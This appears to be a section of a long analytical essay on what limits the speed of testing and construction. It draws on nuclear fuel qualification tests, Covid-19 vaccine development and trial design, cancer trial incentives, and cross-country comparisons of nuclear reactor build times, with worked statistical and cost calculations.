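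If everything except the physical processes took no time, AGR-1 and AGR-2 would still need 3.2 years of full power one after the other, about four months of cooling (as AGR-1 had) and two weeks of heating. The total is 3.6 years, which caps the speed-up at just under 5 times. Irradiating both fuels at once would reduce the minimum to 2 years and raise the cap to about 8.5 times, but a sponsor would have to pay for both tests before either had shown that the fuel worked. The true minimum is longer in both cases because no test reactor runs without stopping.

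### Parallel testing

The number of particles hardly affected how long the irradiations took. Showing that failures are rare requires testing many units, but they can be tested at the same time.

If each particle fails independently with probability p, the chance that n particles all survive is (1 − p)^n. To say with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, we need enough survivors to make that chance no more than 1 − C. For small p this gives

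n ≈ −ln(1 − C)/p

For 95% confidence the numerator is 3.0, so showing that fewer than 1 particle in 10,000 fails takes about 30,000 particles with no failures. Eight of AGR-1's compacts hold that many. Demkowicz gives the corresponding figure for a limit of 1 in 20,000, which is 60,000 particles with no failures. Similarly, a vaccine trial that enrolls more people can count its infections sooner.

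Each failure raises the number of units required. With one failure the numerator is 4.7. With four it is 9.2, so the same claim about 1 in 10,000 would take 92,000 particles. AGR-2's 95% upper limit, 8.1 in 100,000, is much higher than AGR-1's 1.1 in 100,000 because four of AGR-2's 114,000 particles may have failed.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but hundreds of particles in Capsule 1 failed under the same faulty conditions. The engineers would have learned little about how often such conditions arise by putting ten times as many particles in the capsule. Similarly, 30,000 particles from one batch are only limited evidence about the next, which is why the NRC tied its approval to measured properties of the particles.

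### Serial testing and accelerated ageing

Burn-up is the share of the fuel's original heavy atoms, nearly all uranium, that have split. AGR-1 and AGR-2 covered burn-ups from about 7% to almost 20%. As burn-up rises, gas builds up inside the particle and the carbon layers shrink. Each particle has to go through the whole process, so testing ten particles to 2% burn-up doesn't show how one will behave at 20%. Wear in a bearing and creep, the slow stretching of a hot part under load, also accumulate in each part, so testing more parts at once can't replace testing each one for longer.

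Engineers can speed up burn-up by putting the fuel where there are more neutrons. They planned only 500 full-power days for AGR-5/6/7 because its position had a higher neutron flux than AGR-1's. Pham and colleagues say that exposure there built up at less than three times the rate expected in a power reactor. Earlier American and German tests suggest that results stay closer to those from a real reactor when the acceleration is below three. At that limit, 500 days would represent about four years in a power reactor. Faster burn-up also releases more heat in each particle, which changes the conditions the test is supposed to reproduce.

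For ageing caused by chemical reactions or diffusion, the usual method is to raise the temperature. The Arrhenius factor gives the acceleration:

exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Ea is the activation energy, the energy barrier to the reaction, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Both temperatures are in kelvins. For an electronic part with an Ea of 0.7 eV that will work at 55°C and is tested at 125°C, the factor is about 78, so 47 days in the oven are equivalent to ten years of use.

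The result is very sensitive to Ea. If the true value is 0.5 eV, the factor falls to 22 and the same 47 days represent less than three years. To measure Ea, engineers have to run tests at several temperatures, and the coolest test takes the longest.

The formula also fails if the part breaks in a different way when it is hot. An oven at 125°C may soften a plastic seal that would last for decades at 55°C, so a good part fails the test. Similarly, the heat in Capsule 1 helped release nickel that would not normally be near the fuel. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Liquid water may slowly corrode a circuit at 55°C, but it boils away in an open oven at 125°C, so a part that will fail in use passes the test.

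### Models and smaller tests

Fuel researchers have tried to shorten qualification by replacing some large irradiations with calculation. The Department of Energy's *Advanced Fuels Campaign Execution Plan* combines detailed computer models with two kinds of smaller experiment. MiniFuel experiments are separate-effects tests, which isolate one process, such as swelling. FAST experiments accelerate the irradiation of something closer to a complete fuel. The plan reserves large tests under realistic conditions for the final demonstration, so most of the time saved would come from the exploratory stage.

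As of 2026, no power-reactor fuel appears to have won approval this way without a large irradiation test. Developers have made more progress by reusing old data. More than a dozen reactor designs use coated particles, including some in the US reactor pilot programme of 2025 and 2026, and developers whose particles match the tested ones need not repeat AGR-1 and AGR-2. An NRC document describes a method for qualifying a different fuel, in which silicon carbide pellets hold the particles. The method uses data from the AGR tests as its evidence on the particles.

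Some argue that good models make many of the tests unnecessary, and the AGR programme offers some support for this. A thermal analysis showed that the misshapen particles from the cracked kernels would probably fail, so the programme did not spend years irradiating them. Modelling after AGR-1 also led engineers to change some fuel specifications. If models can rule out bad designs early, a developer may need one long irradiation instead of three.

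The usual reply is that a model needs validation on data of the same kind as its predictions. The American models of the early 1990s predicted none of the 700 failures. Most silicon carbide failures in AGR-1 and AGR-2 occurred after the shrinking buffer had stuck to the inner carbon layer and torn it. The models had assumed that the buffer would separate from this layer early, and Idaho National Laboratory had no data on the strength of the bond. The NRC noted that existing models did not include this type of failure.

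For AGR-5/6/7, calculations using the actual history of the test still predicted no failures in Capsules 1 and 3, although instrument readings indicated hundreds in Capsule 1 and about 15 in Capsule 3. Capsule 1 is a slightly unfair example, since the model covered the fuel and much of the trouble came from the probes. But a real reactor can also contain something its designers left out of the model.

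The dispute is mainly about how engineers find out what a model lacks. Once they know that the bond between two layers matters, a small experiment might measure its strength in far less time than a full irradiation takes. But they learned that the bond mattered by irradiating complete particles and cutting open the few that failed.

The NRC will consider particles slightly outside the tested ranges if the applicant gives extra justification, and models could supply part of that justification. A company whose particle differs only slightly from the AGR particle might therefore avoid most of the years of testing that AGR-1 and AGR-2 took. A company with a new coating or a much higher burn-up would probably need another long irradiation.

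## Covid-19 vaccines and what money and fast approval removed

In 2020, American vaccine developers had billions of dollars in public money and a regulator willing to review vaccines quickly. Their progress gives some idea of how much delay remains when funding and approval are no longer the main obstacles.

Moderna, an American biotechnology firm, developed one of the first Covid-19 vaccines with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). This mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make the spike protein found on the virus's surface. The immune system then learns to recognise the spike. The first three dates below come from *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.

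| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna and NIH settle the vaccine's sequence | 2 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 27 July | Phase 3 trial begins | 198 |
| 30 November | Moderna applies for emergency authorization | 324 |
| 18 December | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants it | 342 |

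Vaccines have traditionally taken more than ten years to develop, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*. That period begins with the search for a target and a technology, both of which Moderna had before the virus appeared.

Design took two days in January, so a faster designer, human or artificial, could have saved almost no time. Phase 3, the large trial that tests whether a vaccine prevents disease, took 126 days up to the application, and the FDA took 18 more to decide. These two stages made up 42% of the total time.

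### What got faster

Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of the US health and defence departments, began in May 2020 and supported six vaccines. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the companies mostly followed the traditional steps of vaccine development but ran many of them at the same time.

Much of the time saved was time normally spent waiting between steps. One company said that reviewing its phase 2 data before starting phase 3 would normally take six months but took three weeks in 2020. All five companies that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before their phase 1 trials were complete, although they already had early safety data. At least half of the six companies began human trials before finishing certain animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the trials or relied on data from other vaccines made with the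 same technology.

Setting up trial sites was also quick. Officials conceived a national network for phase 3 trials in April 2020 and had it formally designated in May. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* attributes the speed partly to resources that already existed.

*International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* explains that manufacturers usually wait for trials to show that a vaccine works before they expand a factory. Under Warp Speed, companies began large-scale manufacturing during the trials, in some cases at the government's financial risk. By January 2021 five of the six companies were producing at commercial scale, but the FDA had authorized only two of the vaccines. The doses of the other three would have been worthless if those vaccines had failed.

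The government also agreed to buy doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. It promised Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses, payable once the company had a working vaccine. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* puts Warp Speed's total vaccine orders at $29.2 billion. A contract like Pfizer's guarantees a buyer but leaves the cost of failure with the company. A smaller firm may need money before the results are in, and the programme also paid for development.

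The FDA advised on trial design and reviewed results as they came in. It also accepted less evidence than usual, which shortened the testing. A full licence typically requires at least six months of safety data after the last dose, but the two emergency authorizations were based on a median of about two months. One company skipped the search for the lowest effective dose, knowing that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary.

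The shorter follow-up probably missed little, because most adverse events appear within six weeks. The trials were more likely to miss harms that were too rare for their size. Severe allergic reactions followed about 11 per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine. By the same formula as for failures in reactor fuel, a trial would have to give about 270,000 doses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Since most of these reactions occurred within 15 minutes, watching the same volunteers for another four months would not have helped detect them.

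### What stayed slow

Factories started early but still took months to reach full output, partly because vaccine plants generally increase production in stages. By the end of January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to be available within a week, and there were too few facilities to put the finished vaccine into vials. The government gave vaccine orders priority with suppliers and helped foreign engineers get visas. Two plants had been paid for in advance but lacked trained quality-control staff, so the government arranged for 16 military staff to do the work until the plants could hire their own.

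The immune response also set a minimum time. Pfizer's two doses were 21 days apart and Moderna's were 28, and the safety follow-up started only after the second dose. Researchers then had to wait for volunteers to catch the disease.

### Event-driven trials

Phase 3 vaccine trials are usually event-driven, which means that the main analysis takes place once a set number of volunteers have become ill. Some volunteers get the vaccine and the rest a placebo, and investigators compare the number of infections in each group. If E is the number of infections needed, N the number of people on placebo and r the share of them infected each month, the wait is about

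T = E/(N × r)

Suppose a vaccine trial needs 150 infections, and 0.3% of the 20,000 people on placebo are infected each month. That is 60 infections a month, so the trial takes 2.5 months. Doubling enrolment halves that to 1.25 months. This calculation ignores infections among vaccinated people, which are few if the vaccine works well.

The wait depends just as much on the epidemic. If 0.03% of people on placebo fell ill each month, the same trial would take 25 months, or would need 200,000 people on placebo to finish in 2.5 months. If health workers bring an outbreak under control, it may end before the trial does.

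Adding volunteers also stops shortening a trial at some point. Suppose everyone gets a first dose on the same day and a second 28 days later, and investigators start counting infections two weeks after the second dose. With 20,000 people on placebo, the 150th infection comes after 3.9 months. With 40,000 it comes after 2.6 months, but the two months of safety follow-up after the second dose last until month 2.9. Doubling enrolment therefore saves one month, and going beyond about 33,000 people on placebo saves no more time.

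Moderna's trial had about 30,000 volunteers, half of them on placebo, and the final analysis was planned for when 151 of them had caught Covid-19. Infections rose so fast in the United States in autumn 2020 that the final analysis included 196 cases.

### Cancer drugs and the trials nobody starts

Enrolling more patients makes a trial that measures five-year survival more precise but no shorter, because each patient has to be followed for five years. Some cancer trials compare death rates instead and can finish sooner with more patients, but only if the treatment's benefit shows up early.

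Such long waits may discourage firms from developing a drug at all. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, compare two prostate cancer trials published in the same year. A privately sponsored trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread took 3 years. A trial of a treatment for early, localized cancer took 18 years, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for it.

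Long trials use up patents, which in the United States last 20 years from filing. Drug firms usually file before human trials start. Let t be the years from filing to sale, and let δ be the value of a drug's use next year relative to its use this year, allowing for interest and for the chance that a better drug replaces it. For a firm as patient as society, the patent covers this share of the drug's discounted useful life:

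1 − δ^(20 − t)

If δ is 0.9, the share is 83% for a drug that goes on sale after 3 years and 19% for one that takes 18. A firm values a slow drug even less if it is less patient than society. American law gives some firms back part of the lost time, but this simple version leaves that out.

Budish and colleagues matched patient survival to American registry records of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. They found nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread, where about 10% of patients survived five years. They found about 6,000 for localized cancers, where about 70% survived that long, and fewer than 500 for prevention. Firms' reluctance to run long trials would explain the pattern, but treatments for localized cancers might also be harder to improve, or demand for new ones might be weaker.

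Surrogate endpoints provide a way to test whether weak demand or difficult science explains the shortage of early-stage research. A surrogate endpoint is an earlier measurement that a regulator accepts in place of the outcome that matters, such as survival. The FDA has long accepted measures based on blood cells and bone marrow for leukaemias and lymphomas, so trials for these cancers need not last longer when patients live longer. If either explanation were right, blood cancers with better survival would still have had fewer trials, but they did not.

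Where survival was poor, and a surrogate endpoint would save little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. This rules out the possibility that blood cancers are easier to study in general, but perhaps not that their milder forms are.

Some preference for short trials is reasonable, since society also gains when a drug arrives sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared publicly and privately funded trials. When five-year survival was ten percentage points higher, there were about 9% fewer publicly funded trials, and the drop was about 4 percentage points larger for privately funded ones. The registry listed the sponsor for only about half the trials, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction. All six drugs or vaccines the FDA had approved to prevent cancer either relied on surrogate endpoints or went through publicly funded trials.

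Budish and colleagues then estimated how many more patients would have survived if survival rates for other cancers had improved as they did for blood cancers between 1973 and 2003. The estimated gain averaged 13.2 percentage points in five-year survival, or about one year of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003, that totals around 890,000 life-years, worth $89 billion at $100,000 each (95% confidence interval $7 billion to $172 billion). The estimate includes every benefit shorter trials might have brought, including earlier access to drugs, so the loss from firms' reluctance alone is presumably smaller.

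Critics think surrogates save less time than their supporters claim. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points*, examined 107 approved cancer drugs. Using progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, shortened studies by an average of 11 months compared with waiting for deaths, according to the trade publication the limbic. But the sample leaves out drugs that firms never developed because the trial would have taken 18 years, and a surrogate might save the most time for those drugs.

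A harder problem is showing that the surrogate predicts survival. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* points out that this takes many trials, which offsets some of the time saved. Regulators could approve heart disease drugs for lowering blood pressure or cholesterol because the publicly funded Framingham Heart Study had followed people for decades. Later developers avoided a long wait by using its results, much as reactor companies do by reusing the AGR fuel data. No single firm had much reason to pay for a study like Framingham, because its competitors would have benefited too.

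Another possible remedy is to start the patent when the product goes on sale, though this would not make investors less impatient. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) also mentions a concern that stronger patents could hold back later research.

### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026) concluded that the target was "not yet achievable in many areas". Research funding had fallen again, and the United States had closed the vaccine programme Project NextGen and a group of centres for antiviral drugs. The secretariat's mandate ends in March 2027.

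A trial like Moderna's, with two doses 28 days apart and two months of follow-up, would take 89 of the 100 days, leaving 11 for design, early trials, recruitment and review. Meeting the target requires a single dose, less follow-up or much more work before the outbreak. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is trying to do more beforehand. CEPI's *Strengthening Africa's Outbreak-Ready Evidence Generation Capabilities* (2026) describes its support for "warm" trial sites, which keep trained staff and equipment ready between epidemics.

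An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire strain of Ebola, tested these arrangements in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2026. Lurie and Kelland (2026) report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that CEPI issued its first vaccine contracts within two weeks. Volunteers received the first experimental doses 80 days after the first reported case. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine had reached that stage 65 days after the release of the virus's genetic sequence.

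Money for doses also came early. Gavi, which helps poorer countries buy vaccines, agreed to buy up to 1.5 million doses of one candidate vaccine if its trials succeed. The manufacturer had already made enough active ingredient for more than 500,000 doses, according to The Standard's *Kenya nears Ebola-free status as vaccine deal targets Bundibugyo strain* (2026). Even so, no vaccine had been approved by 30 November, when allAfrica's *Africa Seeks Greater Control Over Vaccine Production and Security* (2026) reported that the outbreak had infected more than 12,000 people and killed over 6,000.

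That was a little under 200 days after the declaration of an international emergency in mid-May. At the same point after the release of the Covid sequence, Moderna was just starting its phase 3 trial. The lack of a vaccine by then therefore doesn't show that the 2026 response was slower than the one in 2020, though both took far longer than 100 days.

### Institutions, luck and earlier science

Some people conclude from Covid that institutions had caused most of the usual delay. The best evidence is that the review between phases shrank from six months to three weeks, although the work was much the same. Vaccines that did not use mRNA also moved quickly. Five of Warp Speed's six vaccines were in phase 3 within about a year of the release of the coronavirus's genetic sequence, including two that used a modified virus and one made from purified protein. *Maintaining Warp Speed* adds that company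 leaders preferred the programme's central management, which could release money quickly, to the fragmented system it replaced.

Others credit luck, high infection rates and earlier science, and most of the scientific work did come before those eleven months. In 1990 researchers injected mRNA into the muscles of mice, and the muscles made the protein it encoded. But the immune system tended to attack foreign mRNA. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of the mRNA's building blocks avoided much of this reaction.

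The spike protein was a separate problem because it changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and antibodies against the wrong shape may protect poorly. In 2017, researchers at NIH and several universities published a way to hold the spike of a related coronavirus in its original shape by changing two of its amino acids. Moderna's vaccine used both this method and the 2005 discovery. It came into use about 15 years after that discovery and about 30 years after the mouse experiment.

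Luck mattered as well. The spike protein turned out to be a good target, and the first two vaccines were each about 95% effective. Researchers have looked for an HIV vaccine since the 1980s with ample public funding and still have none. Covid was also so common that trials recorded enough cases within months to show whether the vaccines worked.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they use different start dates for the delay. Once a target and a technology are available, institutional friction probably accounts for years of the usual delay. But all six companies said earlier work on their technology had helped, so Warp Speed is poor evidence about how fast money could produce a vaccine from an untried technology.

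The delay before 2020 also had causes outside science. Karikó struggled for years to win grants for her mRNA research, and Moderna, founded in 2010, had no approved product when the pandemic began. More money might have produced an mRNA vaccine sooner, but before Covid no government had offered to buy one on anything like the scale of the pandemic orders.

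## Nuclear build times in different countries

The vaccine programmes changed one country's institutions within a few months. Comparing countries that build the same thing is another way to look for institutional friction. Nuclear reactors suit this comparison because a handful of firms build most of them and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) records dates for every power reactor. Construction time runs from the first concrete for the foundations to grid connection or, in some studies, to the start of commercial operation, usually some weeks or months later.

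Average construction times for reactors completed since 1996 vary greatly between countries, according to IAEA figures reported in the Korea Times' *Seoul has second-fastest nuke plant construction time worldwide* (2016). The last column of the table adds the time to grid connection for a more recent reactor in each country.

| Country | Average, months | Reactors in the average | Recent reactor, months |
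|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 46 | 8 | None connected since 2009 |
| South Korea | 56 | 13 | Shin-Hanul 2 (2023), 126 |
| China | 68 | 28 | Zhangzhou 2 (2025), 62 |
| France | 126 | 4 | Flamanville 3 (2024), 205 |
| United States | 272 | 1 | Vogtle 3 (2023), 121 |

China has continued to build reactors at the same speed. South Korea's latest reactors took about twice as long as its earlier average. An American reactor has since been finished in less than half the earlier figure of 272 months, but it still took ten years.

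### What the averages leave out

The American average comes from a single reactor, Watts Bar 1 in Tennessee. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, began building it in 1973 and had nearly finished by 1985, when doubts about the quality of the work led to years of halts, inspections and repairs. The reactor connected to the grid in 1996, the first year the list covers.

The four French reactors all used one new design, the N4. France had also deliberately slowed construction from 1988, when it faced a possible surplus of electricity, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Perspective on Nuclear Construction*. Over a longer period, France looks much faster. Benson (2022), in *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, put the average at 6.2 years for French reactors begun before 1980 and 9.0 years for later ones. The world average was 7.4 years and Japan's was 4.7. Benson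 counted up to commercial operation and excluded any time when work had stopped completely.

The Korea Times also gave a world average of 190 months for 83 reactors. This is probably an average of 15 national averages, in which one American reactor counts as much as 28 Chinese ones. It can't be an average over reactors, because the five countries in the table account for 54 of the 83, with an average of 70 months, and the other 29 would have to have averaged more than 34 years.

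Averages also omit unfinished reactors. IAEA's *Under Construction* (2026) still lists two in Japan, where work began in 2007 and 2010 and stalled after the Fukushima accident. If both connect to the grid after 240 months, Japan's average will rise from 46 months to 85, while its median will hardly change. Abandoned reactors never enter the figures. Benson checked whether this biased the worldwide results and judged the effect negligible, but it matters for particular comparisons. For example, Japan completed four ABWR reactors quickly, while Taiwan began two in 1999 and abandoned them, so the figures include only Japan's.

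A median can also mislead when few reactors finish each year. Statista's *median construction time for reactors since 1981* gives 121 months for 2023, the highest figure in its series. Only five reactors connected to the grid that year, so the median was the construction time of one reactor, Vogtle 3. Slow construction still seems common in larger groups. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report found an average of 10.9 years for 16 reactors connected between 2023 and 2025, according to LB.ua's Ukrainian article *Атомного ренесансу не існує є лише Китай та росія* (2026).

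Very long construction times usually mean that work stopped for a while. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), most reactors under construction for more than ten years have had work suspended at some point, and only an Indian prototype has been under continuous construction for that long.

Much of the permitting happens before the first concrete is poured, so it does not count as construction time. This partly explains Japan's short construction times. Its power companies regularly withdrew proposals that local people opposed, and nearly half of their attempts to find sites failed, but building went quickly in the towns that had agreed. Opposition may add years to construction if it comes after work has begun, but it does not affect the average if it stops a project earlier. Faster authorization, such as the United States is now trying for test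 reactors, would also mostly shorten the time before construction, which these figures do not include.

### The same physics everywhere

The argument for institutional causes is that neutrons and concrete behave the same way in Georgia as in Japan, so a difference in construction time must come from people. The Breakthrough Institute's *China’s Impressive Rate of Nuclear Construction* points out that nearly every Chinese reactor to enter service since 2010 took seven years or less to build. It attributes the troubles of projects in the United States, France and Finland to regulation, markets, politics and society rather than to anything inherent in nuclear power.

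The first half of the argument is sound, because a large reactor that takes 46 months to build in Japan cannot have steps that physically require more than 46 months. If Vogtle 3 had no physically slower steps, physical processes account for at most 38% of its 121 months, and at least 75 months had some other cause. Japanese builders presumably lost some time too, so the physical minimum is below 46 months.

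The 75-month gap reflects both institutional friction and what the builders did not yet know how to do, and comparing total build times can't separate the two. The reactors may also differ, in which case some of the gap is due to physics.

### Size, cooling and other design differences

Benson collected technical data on nearly 600 reactors to see how much of the gap came from design. The data include power, temperature, cooling method and type of containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Benson estimated each feature's effect on construction time by comparing reactors within the same country, so that a design would not look slow just because slow-building countries used it often. Benson then used these estimates to predict how long each reactor would have taken to build in an average country and year.

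The predictions explained about 30% of the variation in actual construction times. A 1,000-megawatt reactor would be expected to take about 69% longer to build than a 50-megawatt one. But predicted times rose little over the decades, while actual times in the West rose much more, so the observed changes in design can't account for the slowdown.

The remaining 70% includes not only institutional friction but also bad management, know-how and anything about the reactors that Benson could not observe, including many of the safety systems. If later Western plants needed more backup pumps and more elaborate wiring, some of the apparent difference between countries is a difference between their reactors. A government may have required those systems, but installing them takes work that faster approvals would not remove.

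Countries also build on different kinds of sites. China has favoured the coast, where barges can deliver heavy parts and seawater can carry away waste heat. Inland plants often need cooling towers. In Benson's data, plants that discharged their heat directly into a river, a lake or the sea took about 13% less time to build than others. That is about 16 months on a ten-year project, far less than the gap between Vogtle and a typical Chinese plant. Japan was the fastest of the five countries, even though earthquake risk should have slowed construction there.

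### Wages and the need for electricity

High wages raise costs, but they explain even less of the difference in build times. Japan was a rich country throughout the period. In *The effect of economic growth, oil prices, and the benefits of reactor standardization*, Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues (2016) found that countries with higher income per person built faster, using data on reactors whose construction started between 1950 and 2013.

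The study also found faster construction where the economy grew quickly in the five years after work began, and where oil prices were high. A power company that expects to sell all its electricity has good reason to build quickly, and banks have good reason to lend to it. In the 1970s, American demand for electricity flattened, and many power companies chose to slow construction rather than cancel, because cancelling would have meant writing off a half-built plant and losing their place in the queue for major components. Some of the American delay was therefore a sensible response to flat demand, and better regulation would not have prevented it.

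American rules changed while plants were being built. After a court ruling over the Calvert Cliffs plant, nuclear companies had to file environmental impact statements. One engineering firm estimated that this and stricter site selection added more than two years to the schedule, counted from the first contract. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to further changes. The American Nuclear Society considers the accident's effect on schedules greater than that of Calvert Cliffs. Benson also found that the accident lengthened construction, but Csereklyei and colleagues found no statistically significant effect.

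Even a well-documented delay can be hard to classify. The Diablo Canyon plant in California was essentially complete in 1973 but did not enter commercial operation until 1985. Protesters and state agencies pressed for closer scrutiny of the earthquake risk, and that scrutiny led to major structural changes to the plant. One could attribute the twelve-year delay to institutions or to starting construction before anyone had understood the site.

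### Local government

Benson proposes that local governments slow reactor construction. People living near a plant bear the risk of an accident while the whole country gets the electricity, so a town or state with substantial powers would tend to use them against the plant. Reactors in federal countries took about 23% longer to build than those in unitary countries, after controlling for observed design, income and nuclear accidents.

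The difference disappeared when Benson compared only reactors of the same model. Either the federal countries were building models that took longer for reasons missing from the data, or too few models had been built in both kinds of country to reveal an effect. India does not fit the theory well, because it has strong state governments but has become much faster at building its own heavy-water reactors. In an earlier draft, Benson had also found that decentralization weakened learning. That result disappeared when data for India and China became available, so such findings can depend heavily on two countries.

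### Standard designs and continuous building

Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel studied cost and construction time together for American and French reactors, because longer projects cost more. In the United States, four suppliers sold reactors, and about twenty architect-engineers, the firms that design the rest of the plant, adapted them for different customers. France had one supplier and one national power company, which did its own engineering. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel concluded that standardization had limited delays and cost increases in France. Construction times from Canada, Britain, Japan and South Korea also supported this conclusion.

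One study found that costs fell by about 10% with each doubling of the number of plants built, but only when the same architect-engineer built the same model again. At that rate, the eighth plant costs 27% less than the first. An American firm that built two plants of one model and then switched to another would have saved 10% on the second plant and lost that saving on the third.

Benson also found that plants with standard designs were finished about 10% sooner, a modest gain compared with the gap between countries. Even a country with a single national buyer may not keep to one design. France had three under construction at once in the late 1970s. But the American Nuclear Society notes that when South Korea revised its standard plant, the new version immediately replaced the old one in every plant still to be built.

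The failure to standardize can itself have institutional causes. Countries with many power companies were less likely to agree on a design, so they had fewer standard reactors. Production know-how was therefore scarce partly because of how the electricity industry was organized.

*World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), from the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, gives a related explanation, which is continuous building. China, Russia and South Korea have kept ordering reactors, so suppliers have had a reason to keep skilled workers and invest in factories. Countries that stopped have had to rebuild their teams, and have had large overruns at Vogtle in the United States, Flamanville in France and Hinkley Point C in Britain. The explanation is plausible because Lockheed lost skills in a similar way between airliner orders.

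Benson found no reliable fall in construction time in the average country as builders gained experience with a family of related reactors. Reactors from families with twice as much experience behind them took about 6% less time to build than others begun in the same year, but buyers may have ordered more of the designs that were easier to build. Learning may be weak because much of the work is done outdoors with a new crew. Factory-made equipment made up only about 21% of the base cost of a typical American plant of the 1980s.

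South Korea's slowdown is hard to explain by a loss of practice, since the country never stopped building for long. But it moved to a larger reactor, the APR1400, and political support weakened. These changes happened together, so their effects are hard to separate by comparing the country with its own past. Such comparisons are still usually more informative than comparisons between countries, because a country's geography, language and legal system stay roughly the same.

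### The dispute over costs

Researchers disagree even more about costs than about construction times. Arnulf Grubler estimated that French construction costs rose 38% with each doubling of experience, which would make nuclear power a rare case of negative learning. Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque later used newly released official accounts to argue that his estimates for the later reactors were too high.

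In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus of the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power, widened the cost comparison to 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs had risen sharply in the United States, risen less steeply in France and fallen in South Korea. They concluded that rising costs are not inherent in the technology.

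Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Grubler replied that the study had used data selectively and that early demonstration reactors distorted the trends. They also objected to its use of overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction, and to its South Korean figures because they came from the country's own nuclear industry.

Overnight cost is a reasonable way to compare engineering between countries with different interest rates, which is why Lovering and colleagues defended it. But it leaves out the interest that accumulates during construction. At 8% interest, a plant with spending spread evenly over five years costs 23% more than its overnight cost by the time it opens. Spread over ten years, the same spending costs 53% more. A country's overnight cost could therefore stay flat while longer construction made its plants steadily harder to finance.

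Benson avoided the argument about costs by studying only construction time, since dates need no currency conversion and are harder to dispute. Unlike dates, however, cost records show what the money was spent on.

### What American builders spent the extra money on

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the rise in American costs. They compared itemised estimates for similar plants from 1976 to 1987 to find which items had become more expensive. They then wrote the containment building's cost as a formula containing the amount of steel and concrete, their prices, wages and how much material a worker installed in an hour, so that they could calculate how much each change had contributed.

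A hypothetical concrete wall illustrates the method. Its labour cost is the volume of concrete times the hours per cubic metre times the hourly wage. If a new safety rule makes the wall 30% thicker and each cubic metre takes 60% more hours, the cost rises by a factor of 1.3 × 1.6, or 2.08. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, in which the thicker wall accounts for 36% of the increase and slower work for 64%.

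Indirect costs accounted for about 70% of the recorded increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. These include engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, but not the plant itself or the labour of installing it. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety regulation explained only part of that rise, and falling productivity on site was another major cause. At recent plants, workers' output was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry's estimating guides assumed. Later plants of a standard design also tended to cost more than the first.

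These results count against the idea that thicker walls and extra equipment caused most of the increase, but they are weaker evidence about regulation as a whole. Supervisors are paid for as long as a project lasts, so indirect costs are partly a result of delay, whatever its cause. Rules can also lower productivity without changing the design, for example when workers have to wait for an inspector. If work fails inspection, the owner pays for the original work, its removal and its replacement. All of these costs would appear in the breakdown as supervision and slow labour.

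### Whether speed travels with the builder

A firm that builds reactors quickly at home should also build them quickly abroad if its speed comes from know-how it can take with it, but should slow to the local pace if the delay comes from the host country. The table groups reactors by design and uses dates from the IAEA's reactor database.

| Design | Reactor | Country | Lead builder from | Months from first concrete to grid |
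|---|---|---|---|---|
| APR1400 | Shin-Hanul 1 | South Korea | South Korea | 119 |
| APR1400 | Barakah 1 | United Arab Emirates | South Korea | 97 |
| Hualong One | Fuqing 5 | China | China | 67 |
| Hualong One | Karachi 2 | Pakistan | China | 67 |
| AP1000 | Vogtle 3 | United States | United States | 121 |
| AP1000 | Sanmen 1 | China | China | 110 |
| EPR | Flamanville 3 | France | France | 205 |
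| EPR | Taishan 1 | China | China | 103 |

The Chinese reactor in Pakistan is the clearest case of a country building as fast abroad as at home. It took as long as the first reactor of its kind in China, although Pakistan has much less industry. According to the Breakthrough Institute, each of the six reactors that China has built in Pakistan took 5.5 to 6 years. However, China supplied much of the finance as well as the builders, so it exported some of its institutions along with its know-how.

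South Korean builders took much longer in the Emirates than their earlier average of 56 months. The new design and South Korea's own politics are better explanations than the move abroad, because Shin-Hanul 1, a reactor of the same design begun in South Korea in the same month as Barakah 1, took almost two years longer. Barakah 1 was also delayed after most of the building was done. It was due to start in 2017, but the newly formed operating company did not get its licence until 2020. The Emirates had hired experienced builders but still had to train operators and set up a regulator.

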